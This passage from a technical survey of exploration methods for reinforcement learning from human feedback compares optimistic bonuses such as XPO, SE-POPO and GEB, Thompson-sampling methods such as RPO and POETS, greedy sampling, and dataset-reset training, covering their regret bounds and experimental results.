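Li and colleagues prove that a common form of the optimistic term has no effect under a KL penalty. They consider a learner that fits the reward with the bonus V = max_π J(π, r) and then computes the Gibbs policy. This learner ends up with the same set of policies as one without the bonus. The proof replaces r(y) with λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)), which represents the same preferences. V then becomes λ log Σ π(y) = λ log 1 = 0 for every policy.

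This looks like a contradiction of XPO's theorem, but the two results make different assumptions.

| | Lemma on the cancelling bonus | XPO's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic term | V | V minus the reference policy's average reward |
| Same term written with π | 0 | λ · KL(π₀ ‖ π) |
| Effect of adding a constant to r | Raises the term | None |
| Candidates | All reward functions | A class Π that contains π* and has bounded log-ratios |
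| Comparisons | Any dataset | One response from the current policy, one from π₀ |
| Conclusion | The bonus changes no policy | Some policy comes close to the best J |

The lemma does not apply to XPO, because the term that cancels in the lemma is not the one in XPO's loss (second row). It does not apply to VPO's objective with a calibration policy for the same reason. In an appendix, Li and colleagues list XPO among the methods whose theory fails, but they also show that the terms XPO, SELM and VPO actually implement meet the paper's own condition for optimism.

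The lemma also needs a reward class that allows any constant shift. If all rewards must lie between 0 and R, even the plain bonus V has an effect, because it raises the reward of an untested response to R without lowering the likelihood of the data.

The plain bonus is harmful for some other divergences. Li and colleagues show that when the penalty is the forward KL divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), the bonus becomes the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over reference responses. This average is largest when π equals π₀, so the bonus pulls the policy back to the reference. XPO uses the same term with the opposite sign.

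Their remedy, the general exploratory bonus (GEB), makes the reward inside the bonus depend on π₀. Under a KL penalty, this amounts to maximising the average of u(π(y)) over reference responses, where u is a decreasing function. They test −π(y), 1/π(y) and arctanh(1 − π(y)), omitting constants. XPO's term corresponds to −log π(y).

Their condition for optimism is that the push to lower π(y) grows with the probability of y under past policies, but they use π₀ in place of those policies. Novelty measured this way doesn't depend on the comparisons, so a response that π₀ rarely gives still counts as unexplored after a thousand comparisons, although the DPO loss may by then keep the learner away from it. The theorem for GEB shows that it meets this condition but doesn't bound the number of samples, so XPO has the stronger guarantee.

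### Which responses to compare

Even a well-chosen optimistic term can fail if the learner compares the wrong responses. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, construct examples of this failure for the methods VPO and XPO use to choose pairs.

Their example for VPO has three responses with rewards 1, 0 and 0, a uniform reference policy, and a calibration policy that gives the good response more than half the time. With probability 4/9, the first pair doesn't contain the good response. The most optimistic reward function then assigns 0 to the good response and R to one of the others, because this maximises the value relative to the calibration policy. The next policy gives the good response with probability at most e^(−R/λ), and comparing the two bad responses never corrects the good response's reward estimate.

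With probability at least 0.16, the learner stays at least 1/2 short of the best J for ½ e^(R/λ) rounds. For R = 1 and λ = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. Li and Yan note that InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, worked best with λ around 0.01 to 0.02. At λ = 0.02 the same formula gives more than 10^21 rounds.

XPO avoids this problem by taking the second response from π₀, but that causes a different problem when π₀ is poor. Suppose π₀ nearly always gives a response with reward 0, while two rare responses have rewards 10 and 8. Against the usual response, the one worth 8 loses about once in 3,000 comparisons and the one worth 10 about once in 22,000, so the learner can hardly tell them apart. A direct comparison between the two would favour the better one 88 per cent of the time.

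Li and Yan prove that, when λ ≤ 1 and each good response has reference probability 1/κ, this way of sampling leaves the learner suboptimal by at least 0.01 for min(κ, e^R/2) rounds, with probability at least 1/64. The 0.01 bound is loose, since a learner that gives both good responses equally often loses about 0.93 at λ = 0.1. The result is consistent with XPO's bound, which already contains e^(2R), but it shows that some exponential dependence on R is unavoidable with this sampling scheme.

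Their own algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and uses the current policy for calibration in the next fit. As the policies improve, the comparisons become more informative. For a single prompt with A possible responses, the regret after T rounds is at most of order

(τ + κ^β T^((β+1)/(β+2))) · poly(A, R, log T),

where β is the KL weight, λ in the notation used so far. The constants κ and τ describe the reference policy: if one response has at least τ times the odds of another in human preferences, π₀ must give it at least 1/κ times the other's probability.

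The factor κ^λ stays small when λ is small. In the two-response problem with π₀(B) = exp(−1/(8λ)), κ is about exp(1/(8λ)), so κ^λ is about 1.13 for every small λ and there is no longer an exponential wait.

Regret grows faster than the usual √T, with an exponent of 0.52 at λ = 0.1 and 0.67 at λ = 1. Reducing the average regret tenfold therefore takes about 126 times as many rounds at λ = 0.1 and 1,000 times as many at λ = 1. Li and Yan conjecture, but don't prove, that any method without exponential factors must have a slower rate of this kind. They also leave open how to extend the result to many prompts. The computational problem is the same as for XPO, because V is convex in the reward, so maximising it together with the likelihood is generally non-convex.

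### Large differences in reward

XPO's factor e^(2R) becomes e^(4R) in the number of samples, which is about 55 for R = 1 and about 2 × 10^17 for R = 10. Large values of R are realistic whenever one answer is clearly correct, because a preference of 99.9 per cent implies a reward difference of 6.9.

*Avoiding exp(Rmax) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) traces the problem to the flat ends of the sigmoid, which also cause the factor ζ in the bounds for reward fitting. Its algorithm, SE-POPO, avoids the exponential factor.

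The optimistic term in SE-POPO is the average predicted probability that the learner's response beats one from a fixed opponent policy. The first opponent is π₀, and after each block of T rounds, the resulting policy becomes the opponent for the next block.

Suppose the opponent's response has reward 0 and the best response has reward 10, so the best response almost always wins. If the learner finds a response that wins 90 per cent of the time, its reward is log 9 ≈ 2.2. This response may be far from the best, but it is a much better opponent for the next block. After about R blocks, the opponent is good enough for comparisons to fall on the steep part of the sigmoid. If a response y has reward at most 1 above the opponent's, the difference in reward between the best response and y is at most 20R times the difference in their probabilities of beating the opponent.

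The algorithm uses about dR⁷ log N / ε² samples to find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best, where N is the number of candidate reward functions and d is the number of features. For R = 10, R⁷ is 10 million, which is large but far below e^(4R). This result answers an open question that Chen and colleagues attribute to the XPO paper.

The theorem assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features of the pair, though an appendix extends it to more general classes. It also requires λ to shrink faster than 1/√T and the KL divergence of the optimal policy from π₀ to stay bounded. The guarantee therefore covers plain reward but not J at a fixed λ. As with XPO, the learner must solve its optimisation problem exactly.

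The full optimistic term also requires new samples from the policy during each gradient step, which Chen and colleagues found too slow. They drop the part that depends on those samples and keep the average of σ(−λ log(π(y′)/π₀(y′))) over the opponent's responses y′. This changes the term by at most λ/2 times a KL divergence from π₀, so the guarantee still holds when λ is small enough.

### Experiments

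The experiments on XPO, SE-POPO and GEB use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and reward models or answer checkers supply the labels. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how many human labels the methods would save.

The 2024 papers offer only early evidence. Xie and colleagues report that exploration helped in the slightly earlier experiments with VPO and SELM. For their own preprint, they trained a Llama-3-8B model for three iterations on large batches of comparisons, with and without XPO's term. XPO scored 29.4 to DPO's 27.3 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, and 27.2 to 24.9 on another, Arena-Hard. They caution that different random seeds can change such scores by 3 to 4 points, so these gains could be noise. After the first iteration, XPO was slightly behind DPO on both benchmarks. The version published in 2025 no longer mentions experiments in its abstract,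 and describes XPO as "simple" where the preprint had "practical".

Two later papers retrained XPO alongside their own methods, again for three iterations, on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Experiment | Test | DPO | XPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Held-out prompts | 72.4 | 73.0 | 73.3 (SE-POPO) |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2 | 36.1 | 38.2 | 40.1 (SE-POPO) |
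| Li and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Held-out prompts | 73.1 | 72.4 | 74.3 to 75.0 (GEB) |
| Li and colleagues, Mistral-7B | Held-out prompts | 78.4 | 79.7 | 79.7 to 81.0 (GEB) |

XPO has an advantage of about two points on AlpacaEval 2 in both papers that report that benchmark, which makes pure chance less likely. On held-out prompts, its difference from DPO ranges from −0.7 to +1.3 points. The rerun by Li and colleagues (ICLR 2026) also includes SELM and VPO. SELM beat DPO by 1.1 points on Llama but lost to it by 0.9 on Mistral. VPO lost to DPO by 1.5 points on Llama and was level with it on Mistral.

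Longer responses may explain part of the gains. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, average response length on AlpacaEval 2 was 2,257 for DPO, 2,346 for XPO and 2,358 for SE-POPO. They attribute the increase to the extra terms, which lower the probability of typical responses and so encourage longer ones. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for length, but the held-out win rates come from a reward model, with no stated correction for length.

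Chen and colleagues also used plain DPO to compare two ways of choosing response pairs. Taking both responses from the current policy gave a win rate of 91.2 per cent over the initial model after three iterations, while taking one from the initial model gave 89.4 per cent. This fits the argument against a weak fixed opponent, but the difference is small. The average rewards printed for that iteration favour the second method, but they appear to be swapped.

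The chat experiments don't isolate the case that motivates exploration, where the reference policy almost never gives a good response. Li and colleagues come closer with 12,000 mathematics problems that the reference model, Qwen2.5-7B, failed to solve in two attempts. They trained on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. With 16 attempts per problem, DPO solved 57.8 per cent of OlympiadBench, and the three versions of GEB solved 64.6 to 65.8 per cent. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, DPO solved 23.2 per cent and the GEB versions 28.2 to 29.5 per cent, but with 30 problems this is a gain of less than two problems.

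These gains over DPO are larger than those of XPO, SE-POPO or GEB on the chat tests, and they occur where theory predicts them. The bonus multiplier ranged from 0.000005 to 50 across versions of GEB, so a developer would have to tune it for each version. The test also excludes the hardest cases, because a problem contributes a training pair only after the model has found a correct answer.

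## Random sampling in place of bonuses

XPO and related methods put optimism into a loss function, but for small λ nobody knows how to minimise that loss exactly. A learner can instead explore by Thompson sampling (1933), which means drawing one reward function at random from those that fit its data and planning as if it were true. The learner makes a new draw every round, so a response with an uncertain reward looks good in some rounds, and the learner tries it then.

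In the first section's two-response problem with λ = 0.01, the Gibbs policy favours the rare response B whenever the drawn reward of B exceeds that of A by more than 0.125. If the drawn difference has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before any data are collected, the policy favours B in 45 per cent of rounds. A learner that compares responses from its current and previous policies then compares A with B about half the time, while Online DPO almost never samples B.

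### Randomised preference optimisation

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm called randomised preference optimisation (RPO). They assume that the reward of a trajectory is θᵀφ, where φ is a vector of d known features and θ is unknown. Each round has four steps:

1. Fit θ̂ to the past comparisons by maximum likelihood (logistic regression), with a limit on its length.
2. Draw θ̃ from a Gaussian distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance β²Σ⁻¹. Here Σ is the matrix of past comparisons from the section on general function classes.
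3. Call a reinforcement-learning oracle, which returns a policy within 1/√T of the best return under θ̃.
4. Run this policy and the previous round's policy once each, and ask a person which trajectory is better.

The number β is the radius of a confidence ellipsoid around θ̂ that contains the true parameter θ* with high probability, and β² is of order κd up to logarithmic factors. Here κ, called ζ in the section on reward fitting, is the inverse of the sigmoid's smallest slope over the possible reward differences. If rewards differ by at most 1, κ is about 5.

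With high probability, the regret after T rounds is at most of order √(κd³T), up to logarithms. The average regret per round therefore falls below ε after about κd³/ε² comparisons. For d = 25, ε = 0.1 and κ = 5, this is about 8 million comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms.

An optimistic learner would jointly search for the best policy and the most favourable θ in the ellipsoid, which means maximising a convex function of the policy. RPO fixes θ̃ before it plans, so it only has to solve an ordinary planning problem.

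### Why a draw is optimistic often enough

Let π′ be the previous policy and φ(π) the average feature vector of a policy π. The largest margin by which any policy beats π′ under θ is

Δ(θ) = max over π of θᵀ(φ(π) − φ(π′)).

A draw is optimistic if Δ(θ̃) ≥ Δ(θ*). Each policy's margin is linear in θ, so Δ is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex.

Rescaling the parameters turns the ellipsoid into the unit ball and the draw into a standard Gaussian vector z. Because Δ is convex, it reaches its maximum over the ball at some point u on the surface, and Δ(z) ≥ Δ(u) + c(uᵀz − 1) for some c ≥ 0. Any draw with uᵀz ≥ 1 is therefore at least as favourable as every parameter in the ellipsoid, including θ*. Since uᵀz is a standard normal variable in any dimension, this happens with probability 0.159, or about one round in six. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use the simpler lower bound 1/(4√(eπ))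 ≈ 0.086.

A typical draw lies about √d times as far from θ̂ as the surface of the ellipsoid. If the learner shrank the noise so that typical draws landed on the surface, uᵀz would have to exceed √d, which has a probability of about three in ten million for d = 25. The wider noise makes the regret bound √d times larger than for optimistic algorithms, so for d = 25 the bound requires 25 times as many comparisons.

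To see why one round in six is enough, write the loss of the new policy π, apart from the oracle's error, as

Δ(θ*) − Δ(θ̃) + (θ̃ − θ*)ᵀ(φ(π) − φ(π′)).

The last term is at most of order β√d times the width of the comparison, which is the length of φ(π) − φ(π′) weighted by Σ⁻¹. The difference Δ(θ*) − Δ(θ̃) is at most zero when the draw is optimistic. When the draw isn't optimistic, the proof compares it with the optimistic draws the learner could have made in the same round. All likely draws lie in the same enlarged ellipsoid, so the difference is at most of order β√d times the average width under optimistic draws. Optimistic draws have probability at least p, so that average is at most 1/p times the average width over all draws.

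The widths of the comparisons the learner makes therefore bound the whole loss. These comparisons reduce later widths, so the widths sum to order √(dT) over T rounds. Multiplying by β√d, which is of order √κ · d, gives a bound of order √(κd³T).

A version of RPO for pure exploration centres the draws at zero. It ignores the estimated reward, so its policies can be poor during learning. At the end, it plans for the average of all its estimates, and the resulting policy is within ε of the best after order κd³/ε² comparisons. With probability at least 0.159, planning for one such draw gives a policy whose comparison with π′ has about 1/√d of the largest possible width. The eigenvector method in the section on hardness has to solve 2d planning problems to reach a similar fraction.

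### Collecting labels in batches

RPO requires a label in every round, so the planner and the people labelling have to wait for each other. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues therefore give a batched version. The learner keeps θ̂ and Σ fixed while it draws rewards, plans and stores pairs of trajectories. It compares each new policy with the best policy under θ̂. The batch ends when labelling every stored pair would multiply the determinant of Σ by more than 1 + C.

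The learner then uses experimental design to choose which pairs to label. It repeatedly chooses the pair that most increases the determinant of Σ, and may choose the same pair more than once. For example, if Σ is diag(101, 2), its determinant is 202. A pair with feature difference (1, 0) would raise it to 204, and one with (0, 1) would raise it to 303, so the learner chooses the second. The learner stops once the determinant reaches the value it would have had with every pair labelled once, or after as many labels as there are pairs.

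The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of T. For d = 25, C = 1, a ridge term of about 1 and features scaled to length 1, a million rounds need at most about 380 batches. People can label all the pairs in a batch in parallel. Batching raises the regret bound only by a constant factor. The theorem doesn't guarantee fewer labels, because in the worst case regret of order √T requires order T labels. The algorithm also still calls the planner once per round.

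The experiments use a simulated cart that has to balance a pole, with synthetic preferences computed from the task's reward. Each run has 30 rounds. A round runs PPO for 30 steps and compares five pairs of trajectories of 150 time steps, so a run uses at most 150 labels. Over ten runs, RPO and its batched versions, with and without experimental design, were all competitive with PPO trained on the true reward, which used 4,915,200 reward evaluations. The version with experimental design reached the highest return and needed the fewest labels.

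These results provide little evidence about the theorem's constants, because the experiments used β between about 1 and 3.4, while the theorem's formula gives at least 4.7 at 95 per cent confidence, even with a single feature. The saving was only in labels, since each run still took 900 PPO steps.

### Learning the dynamics as well

RPO's regret counts only the policies that people compare. If the environment is unknown, the oracle may need many more episodes to learn it, and the bound leaves these out. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) counts every episode but assumes a linear MDP.

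Their algorithm, PR-LSVI, also draws a reward from a Gaussian distribution around the maximum-likelihood fit. It then works backwards through the episode as LSVI-UCB does, but adds Gaussian noise to each regression instead of a bonus. The noise can produce extreme values where data are scarce. Clipping these values would bias the noise and disrupt the optimism argument, so the algorithm replaces the estimate with the largest possible future reward wherever the elliptical width is large.

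PR-LSVI runs in time polynomial in d, H and the number of actions A. For parameters of bounded length, its regret is of order d³H^(5/2)√(κT), ignoring terms that grow more slowly. When d = 25, the factor d³ is 125 times the d^(3/2) in RPO's bound, but RPO's bound does not account for learning the dynamics.

PR-LSVI requests a label only if two randomly drawn rewards would differ on the pair by more than a threshold. In a linear model, this difference is proportional to the pair's width. A threshold of T^(−b), with b at most 1/2, gives regret of order T^(1−b) and requires on the order of T^(2b) labels. No algorithm can achieve a better trade-off in T. Over a million rounds, lowering b from 1/2 to 1/4 reduces the order of the number of labels from a million to 1,000 and raises the order of the regret from 1,000 to about 32,000.

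### Linear rewards, planning and the KL penalty

Both guarantees depend on linear rewards and a working planner. Wu and Sun obtain their planner from the linear transitions, while Schlaginhaufen and colleagues assume one. Linear rewards don't make planning easy. In the earlier 3-SAT example, a single feature can indicate whether the response satisfies the formula in the prompt. The reward is then linear with d = 1, and there is almost nothing to learn, but finding the best response is still NP-hard.

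Neither objective contains a KL penalty, but adding one to RPO changes little in the regret proof. The definition of Δ then subtracts λ · KL(π ‖ π₀) from each policy's return. The penalty doesn't depend on θ, so Δ remains convex and the chance of an optimistic draw stays the same. The penalty also cancels wherever the proof compares the same policies under two rewards. The bound of order √(κd³T) therefore applies to J if the oracle plans for J.

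The logarithmic regret of Zhao and colleagues doesn't follow here, for the same reason as with GOLF. An optimistic draw overestimates only the best margin over the previous policy, not the reward of every response.

The planner would have to sample from the Gibbs policy of the drawn reward. Drawn rewards can lie far outside the range from 0 to 1, so rejection sampling may need even more than the e^(1/λ) draws computed earlier. Clipping the drawn rewards would limit the number of draws, but Δ would no longer be convex in general, and the optimism proof would fail.

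### Posterior sampling for general classes

A general function class has no ellipsoid to draw from. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over candidate functions, multiplies each candidate's probability by the likelihood of the observed preferences, and normalises to get the posterior. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, draw a Q-function from the posterior, follow its greedy policy, and compare the result with the previous policy. To compute the likelihood, they recover the reward at each step as the Q-value minus the expected value of the next state, which requires known transitions.

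The proof uses Bayesian regret, which averages over true Q-functions drawn from the prior. Given the data, the sampled Q-function and the true one have the same distribution, so their optimal values are equal on average and the proof requires no separate optimism argument. The guarantee therefore depends on the prior, whereas RPO's holds for every θ* within the length limit.

The bound uses the Bellman eluder dimension, the complexity measure behind GOLF. The Bellman residual of a candidate f at step h is f_h minus the backup of f_{h+1}. A policy's distribution over states and actions at step h is ε-independent of earlier distributions if some candidate satisfies two conditions:

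- the squares of its average residuals under the earlier distributions sum to at most ε²;
- its average residual under the new distribution is larger than ε in absolute value.

The dimension d is the length of the longest sequence of distributions in which each is ε′-independent of those before it, for a single ε′ ≥ ε. It limits how often a new policy can reveal an error that did not show up in the data from all earlier policies.

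The regret is at most of order

H √(dTβ), with β = 98κ² log(2HN/δ),

where N measures the size of the class. Feng and Fu give κ = 2 for the sigmoid, but its slope never exceeds 1/4, so κ is at least 4. Wu and Sun's formula, 2 + e^H + e^(−H), gives about 150 for H = 5. Then β is above 2 million, and for d = 10 the bound exceeds the largest possible regret for at least the first 5 million rounds, ignoring the constant in front.

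The class must also contain every posterior that could arise, and completeness must hold for this enlarged class. A linear class stays linear when enlarged this way, but for a finite class, T binary labels can lead to 2^T different posteriors, so log N can grow in proportion to T, which makes the regret bound linear in T. Feng and Fu acknowledge this and leave open which other classes remain tractable.

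The main computational problem is drawing from the posterior. With a list of a million candidates, updating the posterior takes a million multiplications per label. One draw can then be used for every response, whereas the bonus of Zhao and colleagues needs a new search over pairs for each response. But a neural network's posterior is a distribution over all its weights, and no known method samples from it efficiently in general. Wu and Sun's algorithm for nonlinear classes, which draws a reward function and a transition model, has the same bottleneck. They suggest approximating the draw by bootstrapping, which trains several models on randomly reweighted data and picks one at random, and which has worked on standard reinforcement-learning benchmarks.

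### Approximate posteriors on language models

A developer could apply RPO to the last layer of a reward model and freeze the layers below. With d = 4,096 features, scoring a response under a drawn reward takes 4,096 multiplications, far fewer than the elliptical bonus requires. But for κ = 5 and ε = 0.1, κd³/ε² is about 3.5 × 10^13 comparisons, and every draw requires training a language model on a new reward.

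An ensemble of policies avoids this retraining. *POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) keeps 16 policies, updates them together, and chooses one at random to write each response. As in DPO, each policy implies a reward through its log-ratio to π₀. Training fits the differences between these implied rewards to observed numerical rewards by least squares. For each policy, each response gets a random weight from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so about 37 per cent of responses have no weight in that policy's training and about 26 per cent count more than once. Up to scaling, a single policy without these weights follows the same gradient as GRPO, a common policy-gradient method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt.

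The 16 policies share all their weights except for small additions to the last layer. On Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, a training round took 127.1 seconds, compared with 118.0 for a single policy. Peak memory rose from 116.0 to 135.5 gigabytes.

Menet and colleagues prove that exact Thompson sampling for the KL-regularised objective has Bayesian regret of order √(Tγ) in J, where γ is the maximum information that T observations can give about the reward under a Gaussian prior. The theorem doesn't cover the ensemble, which can behave differently in the two-response problem. An exact posterior remains uncertain about B until the learner tries it. The policies in the ensemble start out identical and learn only from sampled responses. If every sample is A, all reward differences are zero and no policy changes, so the ensemble takes as long to sample B as its starting policy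 would. With large networks, the policies may still come to disagree about untried responses because weights are shared between responses, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

In experiments with 25 random seeds each, POETS found good candidates with fewer evaluations than GRPO in protein search and other design tasks. It was also more reliable than ToSFiT and FIBO, two other approximations of Thompson sampling. ToSFiT fine-tunes the model using a separate Gaussian-process reward model, and FIBO puts the best candidates so far and their scores into the prompt. Reusing old batches improved POETS further in protein search, while GRPO overfitted to early candidates.

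Menet and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics and on 175 programming problems. Each programming problem had an average of 2.65 public tests, which supplied the rewards, and 37.35 private tests, which were used for evaluation. GRPO overfitted to the public tests, while POETS's gains carried over to the private tests. Random reweighting can reduce overfitting without improving exploration, so this result doesn't show that POETS finds rare good responses. All the rewards in these experiments were numerical scores, which carry more information than a preference between two responses.

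## Relying on the reference policy's coverage

Bonuses, optimistic losses and random draws are all ways of exploring deliberately, and each requires a step that nobody can carry out efficiently for neural networks. A third replacement for bonuses does without deliberate exploration. The learner fits a reward, samples from the resulting Gibbs policy, and relies on the reference policy to produce good responses often enough. Whether this works depends on the reference policy's coverage and the KL weight.

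### How far a Gibbs policy can move

Under the Gibbs policy G, a response y has exp(r(y)/λ)/Z times its reference probability. For rewards between 0 and 1, the numerator lies between 1 and exp(1/λ). Z is the average of exp(r/λ) over reference responses, so it lies in the same range. For every prompt, response and reward function,

exp(−1/λ) ≤ G(y)/π₀(y) ≤ exp(1/λ).

The factor exp(1/λ) is about 2.7 for λ = 1 and about 22,000 for λ = 0.1. Without a KL penalty there is no such limit, because the best policy may put all its probability on a response that the reference policy almost never gives.

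The ratio comes close to its limit only when good responses are so rare that Z stays near 1. It also can't exceed 1/π₀(y), since no probability is above one. In the first section's example with λ = 0.1, the best response's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.98, a ratio of only 9.8. The coverage coefficient, written C_cov below, is the largest ratio of the optimal regularised policy to π₀ over all prompts and responses.

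### Greedy sampling

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this limit to analyse a learner without bonuses. In each round, the learner draws one response from its current policy and one from π₀, and a person picks the better one. The learner then fits the reward to all comparisons so far by maximum likelihood and takes the Gibbs policy of the fitted reward as its next policy.

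By the formula in the section on general function classes, a policy's shortfall in J depends on the variance of the reward error e under a range of Gibbs policies. Without optimism, data from the learner's own policy need not control these variances, but each of these policies is within a factor exp(1/λ) of π₀. If v is the variance of e under π₀, then

shortfall ≤ exp(1/λ) · v/(2λ).

With n comparisons of pairs from π₀, v shrinks like 1/n. The number of comparisons needed therefore grows like 1/ε, as with optimism, but with an extra factor of exp(1/λ).

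For online learning, the printed theorem gives a regret bound of order exp(η) · d · log(NT/δ), where η = 1/λ, N is the number of candidate rewards and d is the eluder dimension for differences in reward. The proof gives 4η · exp(2η + 1) in place of exp(η). The table shows this factor next to the largest possible gap between the reference policy's J and the best J.

| KL weight λ | Largest ratio exp(1/λ) | Largest shortfall of π₀ | Factor in the regret bound |
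|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.025 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.12 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 0.67 | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 0.94 | 8 × 10⁸⁹ |

When regularisation is strong, the factor is small, but there is little to gain from learning. With 2^20 candidates, d = 10, λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound improves on always using the reference policy only after about 190,000 rounds. At λ = 0.1 there is much more to gain, but the bound is vacuous, at 1.6 × 10¹³ after a million rounds.

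The bound also shows no benefit from sampling the learner's own responses. The proof relates the intermediate policies to π₀ and then π₀ to the current policy, so exp(1/λ) appears twice. It would appear only once if both responses came from π₀.

The offline version fits the reward to a fixed set of comparisons and returns the Gibbs policy for the fitted reward. When the pairs are drawn from π₀, the theorem requires 6η · exp(2η + 1) · log(N/δ)/ε comparisons, or 13 trillion for the same N and δ with λ = ε = 0.1. Combining the inequality above with the paper's estimate of the reward error lowers this to about 150 million. The pessimistic algorithm in the section on reward fitting avoids the exponential factor when the data cover the optimal policy well, but it needs a bonus for every response.

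Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factors are necessary. The first section's two-response problem shows that greedy sampling can't avoid them entirely. Suppose the class contains two reward functions, one rating the rare response B above A and the other rating it below. They fit the data equally well until a pair contains B. If the learner wrongly chooses the second, its policy gives B even less often than π₀ does. At λ = 0.01, the learner then waits about 270,000 rounds on average for such a pair. The proof's exponent may still be far too large, since exp(2/λ) is about 7 × 10⁸⁶ here.

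### Preferences without rewards

Greedy sampling also works when no reward function can explain people's preferences, for example when they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The goal is then the equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to produce the preferred response, each with a KL penalty. At equilibrium, both players use the same policy π, which satisfies

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(P(y)/λ),

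where P(y) is the probability that people prefer y to a response drawn from π. Since P(y) lies between 0 and 1, the limit on the ratio still holds.

This gives logarithmic regret, whereas the guarantee for an earlier optimistic method required on the order of 1/ε² samples. The hidden constant is even larger than before. In the proof, d · log(NT/δ) is multiplied by about 130,000 at λ = 1 and 2 × 10⁴³ at λ = 0.1. The learner also has to compute an equilibrium in every round. In the experiments, Wu and colleagues computed it by repeatedly substituting π into the right-hand side, and this converged.

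The experiments used six possible responses, feature vectors of length five and λ = 1, with five repetitions. Greedy sampling had slightly higher cumulative regret than the optimistic methods, but its regret grew at a similar rate. Further runs with λ = 1/2 and 1/3 also converged. At λ = 1/3 the ratio to π₀ is at most 20, so these runs don't test regularisation weak enough to make the bound useless.

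### Two-stage sampling

Sampling in two stages can keep the coverage factor from multiplying the whole sample size. This idea comes from *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024), whose analysis Wu and colleagues build on.

In a simple version with numerical rewards, the learner first samples from π₀ until its reward estimate is within λ/2 of the truth for every response. Any two Gibbs policies whose rewards are that accurate give each response probabilities that differ by a factor of at most e² ≈ 7.4. The learner then samples from its own estimated policy and refits the reward among the functions that remain plausible. In this second stage, e² replaces exp(1/λ) in the bound on the shortfall.

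The offline bonus is computed from C(x, y), which measures how poorly data from π₀ determine the reward of a response. Let C_max be its largest value. Ignoring a factor of log N, the first stage needs on the order of C_max/λ² samples and the second on the order of 1/(λε). For C_max = 1,000, λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, these are 100,000 and 10,000 samples. A single stage with data from π₀ would need on the order of C_max/(λε), or 10 million.

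The first stage requires accuracy on every response, including worthless ones. A single bad response with a probability of one in a million, as in the section on reward fitting, can raise the number of samples this stage needs to 100 million.

### Other divergences

The limit exp(1/λ) is specific to the KL penalty. In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu and colleagues study penalties of the form E₀[f(π(y)/π₀(y))], where f is convex and E₀ averages over reference responses. The usual KL penalty has f(x) = x log x. For suitable f, the optimal ratio x = π(y)/π₀(y) solves

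f′(x) = (r(y) − c)/λ,

where c makes the probabilities sum to one.

The choice of f changes how much the learner depends on coverage. Adding (x − 1)² to x log x gives a mixture of KL and chi-squared penalties. At λ = 0.1, the ratio of the optimal policy to π₀ never exceeds 5.2 under this mixture, compared with 22,000 under KL alone. Data from π₀ therefore cover the policy well, but the policy can't make much use of a rare good response. Under the forward KL divergence, with f(x) = −log x, the ratio has no upper limit at λ = 0.1. If there are two responses, with rewards 1 and 0, the optimal policy gives the better one at least 90 per cent of the time, however rare it is under π₀.

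This paper gives no proof for greedy sampling with general f. Its logarithmic regret bound is for an optimistic algorithm, which still needs a bonus, and the bound contains a constant that depends on f. This constant is 1 for KL and below 1 for the mixture. For forward KL, it equals the largest ratio between the candidate optimal policies and π₀, so poor coverage increases the regret bound even though the learner explores.

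A second algorithm uses no bonus and draws responses more often where a small change in reward would change the optimal policy most. For the KL penalty, it samples both responses from the fitted Gibbs policy in slightly under half of the rounds. In the other rounds, it multiplies that policy by exp(r̂) for one response and by exp(−r̂) for the other, where r̂ is the fitted reward. At λ = 0.1, this changes the exponent only from 10r̂ to 11r̂ or 9r̂, so a response that is rare under the fitted policy remains rare.

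This algorithm's shortfall eventually falls like 1/T, but the theorem gives no bound on how many rounds that takes. In simulations with ten responses, the algorithm did better than both the optimistic algorithm and greedy sampling. The mixed penalty also gave smaller shortfalls than KL, but the shortfalls are measured against different objectives, so this doesn't show that the resulting policy is better.

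### Restarting from partial texts

The methods so far treat a response as a single action. A language model can also continue any partial text, which lets a developer choose where training episodes begin. Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, use this in an algorithm called DR-PO:

1. Fit a reward by maximum likelihood to labelled pairs of responses from the fine-tuned model π₀.
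2. Pick a stored response at random, cut it off at a random token, and let the current policy finish it.
3. Score the completion with the fitted reward, and record the log-ratio between the current policy and π₀ as an estimate of the KL penalty.
4. After a batch of completions, estimate the values by regression, update the policy and return to step 2.

DR-PO needs oracles for maximum likelihood and least-squares regression, but no bonus or confidence set. Both oracles meet the standard in the first section. The theoretical analysis uses natural policy gradient updates, which limit how much the action probabilities change at each step. The experiments use PPO, which approximates these updates.

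The guarantee holds for general function classes with finitely many samples. Up to a small error, the learned policy earns at least as much true reward as any policy that the dataset covers. Unlike the results on demonstrations, this doesn't require a near-optimal expert. But if the dataset covers only mediocre policies, the learned policy may be mediocre too.

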